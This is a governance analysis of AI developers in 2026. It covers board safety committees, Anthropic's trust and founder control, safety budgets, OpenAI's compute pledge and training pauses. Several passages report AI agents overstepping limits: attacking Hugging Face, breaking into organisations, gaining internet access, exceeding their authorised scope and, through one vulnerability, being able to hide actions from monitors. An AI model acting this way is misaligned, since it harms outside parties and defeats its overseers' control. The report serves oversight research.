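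Christiano brings the committee technical knowledge and open criticism of the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's choice of a director who says this in public is mildly encouraging. But he is one member of a committee, and his appointment shows little about whether its majority would overrule an executive.

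### Has the committee ever reversed a decision?

The best public evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or further data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

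This is evidence of conduct, and it is stronger than anything in the memorandum. It shows that the committee sometimes acts before a release and that its questions can delay one. But Kolter did not describe the committee overruling executives who had decided to release a model, and no public record describes it halting a release that OpenAI's leaders were determined to make. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether the executives already wanted more time. The lack of pushback from OpenAI's leaders could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they were willing to give.

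The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 raises the harder question of what the committee knew. Not For Private Gain pieced together the warning signs from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. A team noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

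The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. If nobody did, the committee could not use its powers when they would have mattered most. If somebody did, its response would show whether it reviews the company's decisions or only hears about them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, so it will be examining a period in which its own supervision may have failed. The attorneys general should therefore ask for the committee's papers from May to July 2026 rather than rely only on its later account.

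### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic explained that the law lets a public benefit corporation's directors balance public interests against profit, but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders. The Trust is supposed to hold them accountable as well.

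The founders are the other main source of power. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says they do so through a single special share, held by an entity called Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote every other shareholder on these matters. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* says the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own and is not diluted when the company issues new shares.

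To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to work through the board. They could try to persuade its directors or replace up to four of them, after which the new majority could instruct or dismiss the chief executive. This gives the Trust considerable influence over Anthropic's direction over several years. It is much less useful in the last week before a launch, when the trustees might have only days to learn of a problem and act.

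Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on releases. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, for changes to the policy but not for decisions to proceed with a model. For those decisions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only had to share the decision and the supporting report with the board and the Trust before moving forward. Such notice lets directors object, but executives do not have to wait for an answer. Readers of later versions can check which decisions need approval and which need only notice.

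The Trust's power over the board may also be less secure than the four seats suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, so overruling the Trust would not be easy. But the founders and employees are colleagues whose wealth depends heavily on the same shares. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees could both make that threat and vote.

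Some of the people under review help choose the reviewers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for that task, but companies with a single controlling shareholder are exempt. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, notes that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust controls most of the board. The Trust's control, which was meant to make the board more independent, has therefore allowed an executive to help choose directors.

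The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience from running a business in which safety trials can stop a valuable product, but he also has a very large company to run. Anthropic announced that the trustees include Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Experienced generalists can ask good questions, but they will need their own technical staff to know whether the answers are right.

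A serious argument for founder control is that ordinary investors may want faster releases, and founders with a majority can refuse them. The company warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Founder control protects leaders from outside pressure whether or not they are sincere, so it can help Anthropic keep its commitments but gives outsiders no evidence that it will.

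### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta rely on ordinary corporate boards. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an audit and compliance committee that reviews the company's major risks, and Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee. These committees also deal with matters such as accounting, privacy and legal compliance, which leaves them less time for AI safety. Neither committee has a published power to stop a particular model, although both companies have signed the September 2026 White House accord, which calls for a board committee.

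Shareholders have little power to demand more from Meta because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. According to The Straits Times, the company resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The dispute shows how long a founder-controlled company can hold out against its investors, though it was not about catastrophic AI risks.

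xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive. An outsider assessing its board should ask whether any director could refuse him a release and keep the seat afterwards.

Publicly traded American companies must disclose how many times the full board and its audit, nominating and compensation committees met during the year. At Alphabet and Meta, the audit committee also oversees risk. If that committee met four times in a year with a dozen major model releases, it cannot have met separately about each one before launch. But the rule does not cover a separate safety committee such as Anthropic's, and the number of meetings does not measure their quality.

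### Records of real review

An outsider needs the board's own records to learn what happened in a meeting. A company can produce any of these records for show, so the outsider should compare them with one another and with the release dates.

| Record | What points to real review | How a company can stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The directors discussed the model before executives fixed the launch date | List a long safety discussion but hold it after the decision |
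| Papers | The directors had the test results and the advisers' original recommendation several days ahead | Send a polished summary, or hundreds of pages the night before |
| Dissent | The minutes record a specific objection and the managers' answer | Script a harmless question, or settle real disagreements by telephone |
| Follow-up | Someone other than the responsible manager confirmed that the company met the board's conditions before release | Mark a condition as complete on the manager's word |
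| Private sessions | The directors met safety staff with no executives in the room | Let the executives choose which staff attend |

Follow-up on a board's decisions is probably the hardest evidence to fake, because it leaves records outside the boardroom. If directors required another week of testing, there should be test logs from that week and a later release date. Minutes are much easier to shape, since lawyers often edit them after the meeting with future lawsuits in mind. A lack of recorded dissent is therefore weak evidence that the directors were passive.

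As with releases, the outsider should choose which meetings to examine, because the company could leave out the ones that reflect badly on it. Suppose a committee meets twelve times a year, and at three of those meetings the directors only listen to a presentation. An outsider who picks four meetings at random has about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of those three, since only 126 of the 495 possible selections miss them all.

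Companies can reasonably object that directors will speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read their words. Showing the records in confidence to a regulator would address much of this objection. California's attorney general could already ask for them at the meetings the memorandum provides for, which are twice a year with the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee and at least quarterly with senior people from the company. The memorandum does not mention meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so the attorney general would have to request those meetings as well.

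## Money, staff and computing power for safety

Spending on safety is better evidence of leadership backing than statements, minutes or organisation charts, which cost a company almost nothing to produce. Chips and researchers are expensive, and a developer that assigns them to safety cannot use them to train a better product at the same time. Spending also leaves records in several departments: payroll shows who worked where, and the software that schedules jobs on a computing cluster logs who used which chips and for how long. A company would have to falsify several of these records consistently to fake a year of safety research.

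A reviewer can measure the money, full-time staff, computing power ("compute"), access to models, and time before launch that a developer provides for safety work. Researchers cannot run large experiments without compute, and testers who see only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests may underestimate what it could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Time adds the least to the budget but is often the hardest to get, because every extra week of testing can delay revenue.

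An approved budget is only structural evidence. Leaders can authorise forty safety posts and fill only ten, so a reviewer needs to know what the company spent.

### What the EU Code and company frameworks require

Measure 8.2 of the EU Code of Practice, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory's "management bodies" (its executives and the board that supervises them) to oversee the resources that go to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources must be appropriate to the risks and include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

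The Code sets no amounts. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company and a regulator could reach very different figures. Under a more specific appendix on testing, evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough compute to repeat long tests, and engineers to fix faults that make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and testing methods. Anyone who knows when testing began can check whether that much time passed before release.

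The other requirements are hard for outsiders to check. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. A cut to a safety team's budget should count as one of the "key decisions" that companies track for the EU's AI Office. The Code does not mention budgets when it describes those decisions, so the office should explicitly ask for budget information.

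Developers' own frameworks can be just as vague. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources, but "sufficient" was no more precise there than in the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and other developers with the Code's measures on responsibility and resources. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced those versions. A useful check is whether the newer ones set a minimum level of resources and specify what happens to a release if the safety team runs short. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, gives resource allocation its own heading, which makes an omission easy to spot.

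### What developers disclose about staffing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time technical staff each team had. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including preparedness, alignment evaluations and the study of models' internal workings. Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

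A list of teams shows little about resources, since a subteam could have two members or fifty. Such lists also go out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as one of its two safety leaders and listed preparedness first, but he soon left, and accounts of the preparedness team now conflict. Developers may reasonably worry that exact figures would help competitors recruit their staff, but a range such as "20 to 50" would reveal little.

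Departures are easier to count than total safety staff because researchers often announce when they leave. Fortune (2024) named eight people, in addition to two team leaders, who had left OpenAI during an exodus of safety researchers. But a count of departures leaves out new hires and transfers, so it cannot show whether the number of safety staff rose or fell.

The survey gives more information about time. Two developers said that the longest continuous access they gave an external tester before release was more than two weeks. They did not choose "more than three weeks", which was also an option, so the true figure was probably between 10 and 15 business days. The Code's example of 20 business days also covers designing the tests and analysing the results, some of which testers can do without the model, but the gap still deserves an explanation. OpenAI also said that its external tests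 finished after broad internal deployment, so many of its own staff were using the model before the outside testers had completed their work.

Estimates of safety's share of spending are easy to misread. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly requires 20 percent extra computing power. If this means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring would take up a sixth of the company's compute if OpenAI monitored everything, and less if it monitored only some of its work.

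### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. It called the team its main research bet on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute. It said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

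Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" compute in between, but that leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

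Five sources said the shortages had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, while another said they had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If so, the team's resources depended on one man's standing with his colleagues, and no other executive took responsibility for keeping the pledge.

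The anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or shares, all said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is limited evidence that OpenAI was breaking its pledge, because the pledge ran for four years. A company that provided the compute at an even pace would have delivered only about 4 of the 20 percentage points by mid-May 2024.

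The rejected requests are more damaging. Leaders knew they had promised the effort a large amount of compute, yet they turned down its main team's requests for more. OpenAI might have planned to provide most of the compute later, but one source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or a small amount followed by nearly everything in the fourth year. An executive who intended to keep the promise could easily have told the team which schedule to expect.

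That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, how it would honour the pledge and, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. Altman repeated this the next day in a post reproduced by NDTV (2024). In his answer about the pledge, Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had used towards it.

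OpenAI's response is partly fair, because it said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the safety of ChatGPT as separate work. If every kind of safety work counts, the company could meet much of its commitment with work it already had to do to sell its products. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still deliver what it promised, and a reviewer with access can still check whether it does.

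### Twenty percent of what?

The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", and news reports used similar words. Both left out the phrase "secured to date", which matters because 20 percent of the computing power a quickly growing company has already secured can soon be much less than 20 percent of its total.

Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, so it owes 20. Its capacity over the next four years is 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total. If it delivers all 20 units, safety gets 1.3 percent of that total (20 / 1,500). The table compares this with other ways to read or schedule the pledge.

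| Reading of the pledge (illustrative) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. The company could also leave most of that compute until the end. Safety researchers would then get 3 of the first 700 units, or 0.4 percent, during three years in which the company may release several generations of models. The company would still keep its promise, and would spend less doing so if the price of computing had fallen by then.

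"Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could mean chips already running, chips on order, or capacity in unbuilt data centres. Outsiders can check a pledge only if it defines the total, gives a yearly schedule and specifies which work qualifies.

Staff numbers have the same problem. If a safety team grows from 25 to 40 people while the company grows from 500 to 4,000, the company could truthfully announce a 60 percent increase in safety staff, even though the team's share of the workforce has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent.

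### What counts as safety

Much of a developer's work makes its models both safer and easier to sell. Training a chatbot with human feedback teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to give answers customers like. Content moderation protects users and the company's reputation. Security stops thieves from taking a model that could help them carry out attacks, and protects a valuable trade secret.

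The share of compute that a developer reports using for safety can depend more on how it defines safety than on how it allocates its compute. For example, a developer that uses 1,000 units of compute in a year might use 10 on alignment research, 15 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 25 on security, 50 on moderation and 100 on training with human feedback. It could report a safety share of 1 percent if it counts only alignment research, 20 percent if it counts all five, or several figures in between.

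In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. This makes Z.ai's answer easier to interpret, because the company described its ten or more staff as working on product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. Security counts as a resource for a safety framework, since most frameworks promise to protect models from theft, but it should be listed separately so that it doesn't hide a fall in testing. When Anthropic moved engineers to security work in August 2026, for example, a combined figure would have shown more people on safety, but not whether any of them had come from other safety teams.

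Reorganisations make safety staff harder to count. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it, but they may also spend half their week on product work while the company still counts them as full-time safety staff. Timesheets or project records can help, though researchers at many companies fill these in carelessly.

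Charitable pledges can also make a company's safety spending look larger than it is. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. Some of this will pay for independent testing and safety research, which may be very useful. But the total also covers curing diseases, and grants to outside groups do not give OpenAI's own evaluators more chips or time. A reviewer should therefore not count the pledge as part of the company's safety budget.

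### Checking the company's records

A reviewer with access to internal records can compare what leaders promised with what the safety teams received. The table shows what such a review might find at a hypothetical developer after one year.

| Resource (illustrative) | Promised or requested | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | 5 units | 4.1 units labelled "safety" in the job logs, of which about 2.6 qualify |
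| Requests for extra compute | 30 | 9 approved |
| Safety posts | 40 | 31 filled; 6 vacant for more than six months |
| Evaluation time before a major release | 20 business days | 11 |

The job logs show the total compute labelled as safety research, but a reviewer has to check that the labels are accurate. The reviewer could select 50 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and examine what each one did. If 18 were ordinary product work, about 36 percent of the labelled compute would not qualify, leaving roughly 2.6 units. Given the sample size, the true figure would probably lie between 2.1 and 3.2, well short of the promised 5. The reviewer and the company should agree on a definition of safety research before the reviewer opens the logs, to avoid disputes over how to classify each job.

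Reviewers can learn little from refused safety requests unless they compare them with other teams' requests, because chips are scarce at every developer and leaders turn down product teams too. If a company approved 30 percent of requests from safety teams and from everyone else, the refusals would show only that it was short of chips. If it approved 30 percent of safety requests but 70 percent of product requests, its leaders evidently cared more about products. Kahn's sources did not provide this comparison for OpenAI, although the Superalignment team had a stronger claim than most because the company had publicly promised it compute. Reviewers should also interview the safety researchers, since a team that expects a refusal may stop asking.

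A safety post may stay vacant through no fault of the company, because few people can do this work and several rich companies want to hire them. The reviewer should find out when recruitment began, whether the salary matched offers for similar product jobs, and whether an executive froze the post. A freeze that applied only to safety teams would be much stronger evidence than a slow search that leaders don't back safety work.

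The count of evaluation time should start when testers receive a near-final model and end when executives decide to release it. Counting days spent testing an early version can make a rushed evaluation look thorough. Small changes between the tested and released versions are normal. Google DeepMind, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. But the count should start again after a substantial change.

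Companies rarely give outsiders the access all of this requires, and auditors' rights to see such records vary. A developer could still publish the totals and let a reviewer confirm them privately, without revealing what its researchers are working on.

### Does spending matter if the results are poor?

The main objection to counting resources is that it measures inputs rather than results. A large safety team working on the wrong problems can achieve less than a small one that finds a cheap, effective method. Ranking developers by spending would reward waste and overlook the power to stop a release, which costs nothing until somebody uses it.

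These are good reasons not to treat spending as a measure of safety, but weaker reasons to ignore it when judging leadership backing. Leaders decide how many people and chips their researchers get, even though they cannot order them to make a discovery. A budget too low to carry out the company's own promises is also informative.

Comparing a company's safety resources with what its framework requires is probably a better test than safety's share of spending. Suppose a framework requires 12 evaluations for each major model, each evaluation takes 60 person-days, and the company releases six such models a year. The evaluations would take 4,320 person-days a year. At 220 working days per person, the company would need about 20 full-time evaluators, plus staff for research and incident response. It might manage with fewer evaluators by automating tests or reusing earlier results, but if it has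 only eight, its leaders should be able to explain how the work gets done.

An outsider can attempt this calculation using the framework, the release history and a rough staff number. Most developers already publish the first two, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left the staff number out of their survey answers.

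## What leaders do when safety is costly

Staffing and compute show how leaders treat safety in an ordinary month, but they show less about what leaders do when a safety rule would delay a launch or lose the company customers to a competitor. Several developers faced that situation in 2026. To judge how their leaders responded, an outsider needs a record of what each company promised, what happened to each promise, and each occasion on which the company gave something up for safety.

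### A ledger of promises

The list works best as a table with one row per promise, showing its text, owner, deadline and outcome, and what it required the company to give up. A promise can be kept, kept late, broken, or changed before it is tested. The last outcome is the easiest to miss, because a company that rewrites a promise a month before it applies has technically not broken it. Whoever maintains the table should therefore save the wording on the day the company publishes it.

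| Promise | Owner | Deadline | Outcome | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models for dangerous capabilities every three months | Responsible Scaling Officer | Every three months | Late by three days in 2024; Anthropic then doubled the interval | Little |
| Anthropic: design tests with a sixfold scaling buffer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Each round of tests | Broken in one domain, by its own account; Anthropic then dropped the figure | Little |
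| Anthropic: define the tests for each safety level by the time it builds models one level below | Responsible Scaling Officer | First models at level 3 (May 2025) | Changed before a test, in March 2025 | None |
| Anthropic: apply level 3 safeguards to models that might help make biological or chemical weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Before release | Kept in May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard that month | "Reasonable", by its own account |
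| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When a model reaches a threshold | Changed before a test, in February 2026 | No lost training; some lost trust |
| Anthropic: launch ambitious security research projects | No named executive | Set in its roadmap | Kept by April 2026, by its own account | Unpublished |
| OpenAI: give superintelligence alignment 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 | No clear owner after May 2024 | July 2027 | Open | Unpublished |
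| OpenAI: halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or delegate | When a model reaches the threshold | Apparently kept in August 2026, with some work continuing under new controls | Delayed research; amount unpublished |

Most of the rows are about Anthropic because it publishes the most. It keeps a dated list of every version of its policy, and in October 2024 it reported its own lapses, which it said posed minimal risk. Counting the bad rows is a poor way to rank companies, because a developer that promised little and kept no record of its changes would have few of them.

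The rows do show a pattern, though, of Anthropic moving its rules closer to its practice. When it missed the three-month interval, it extended the interval to six months. When some of its tests did not establish the sixfold buffer (a margin between the model tested and a dangerous one), it replaced the figure with a request for informal estimates. Its reasons were plausible. The short interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. But a ledger should still record the pattern, even if each change was sensible.

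An entry that marks Anthropic's level 3 safeguards as "kept" also needs a note. Anthropic did put these stricter protections against misuse and theft in place, but on 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger was many outsiders getting past the safeguards.

### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

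In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The leaders responsible for the decision can be identified, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them.

The old pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace to a 2023 footnote that covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened it considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if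 competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count a speedup from AI tools that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The promise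 to delay therefore does not cover most of the dangerous models Anthropic might build before reaching that threshold, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, but it does not set a test result that would oblige the officer to refuse. The commentator thezvi slightly overstates the problem in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by complaining that the policy has no gate before release.

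Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, although it could always revise the policy. A commenter on his post replied that the old text read as unconditional, which made the change "massive". The commenter has the stronger argument about the wording. A company that benefits from a promise's reputation has some duty to correct people who think the promise is firmer than it is, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to do so.

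### Would one company's pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it withdrew the pledge before it had to decide whether to pause.

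Whether a careful developer reduces catastrophic risk by pausing depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose, in invented units, that the developer contributes 2 points of risk and its competitors contribute 5. A pause removes the 2 points, but the competitors' contribution rises as they take over the developer's customers and researchers. If it rises by 1 point, the total falls from 7 to 6, and if it rises by 3, the total grows to 8. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company making the estimate earns more if the answer favours continuing.

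A further reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND reported that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

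They also give the best reply. A pause would show governments and competitors that a leading developer considered the danger serious enough to lose money over, which might produce the collective action that Anthropic wants. Admitting in a report that risk is unacceptably high while continuing anyway would have much less effect. Anthropic could also have replaced the pledge with promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

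Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more positive than they began. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. If they are right, the old pledge was weaker evidence of leadership backing than it seemed, and removing it did more to reveal the company's existing intentions than to change them.

### Conditions on what competitors do

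Other developers besides Anthropic have made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its 2025 framework, since replaced, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a competitor could change the result by releasing an equally dangerous model first.

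OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check because using it requires a public announcement. OpenAI would break its own framework if it relaxed its safeguards without saying so. Google's wording gave outsiders no similar event to look for.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But in each case the pause depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first. A leader can support such a pause sincerely, but that support doesn't require their company to do anything until the others agree.

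### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, which it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

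OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, so part of the slowdown was arguably mandatory. The attack also made some response unavoidable. OpenAI did not say whether Altman ordered the pause, accepted a recommendation or learned of it from the research leaders.

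In September OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that the August pause had put "this commitment into action". Anyone keeping a ledger of commitments should not accept that description unless the commitment appears in an earlier text, because a company can write a promise to fit something it has already done. The framework's rule about Critical models is a better candidate for the commitment, since it predates the pause by more than a year.

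The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power used to investigate the attack, which do not cover the pause itself. Other research and work on customer products continued, so OpenAI could have moved many of the idle chips to other jobs. A reviewer would need to know how many chips sat idle and how many days each launch was delayed.

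Some less visible choices may be more informative. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other projects waiting to restart. It also changed who can stop a run. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This lets people below the chief executive stop a run without having to persuade anyone first, and the alert logs will record whether they do.

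The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed without internet access on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The pause looks more serious because OpenAI used it to attack its own defences rather than just waiting.

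Outsiders still have to take much of the repair on trust. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI has promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could make such checks routine.

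### Shelved releases, halted tests and a lost contract

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of leadership backing than either pause, because the reported trigger was a test result, not an attack on another company. Still, the decision followed two embarrassing incidents, and customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have given up little revenue. By late October, thezvi was expecting a version 6.2. If OpenAI soon releases that version with the same problem, the decision to shelve 6.1 will be weak evidence of commitment to safety.

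Anthropic's August measures also followed a breach. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and moved engineers to security. Its policy did not require any of this, since neither of the two situations in which it promises delay had arisen. Anthropic was evidently still willing to stop some work after removing the pledge, although pausing some training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing a frontier model.

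The evidence from Meta is weaker. In September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay supported his argument, so he had a reason to mention it. Before recording the delay as evidence of leadership backing, an outsider would need to know the original launch date, what problem testers found, and what Meta changed before release.

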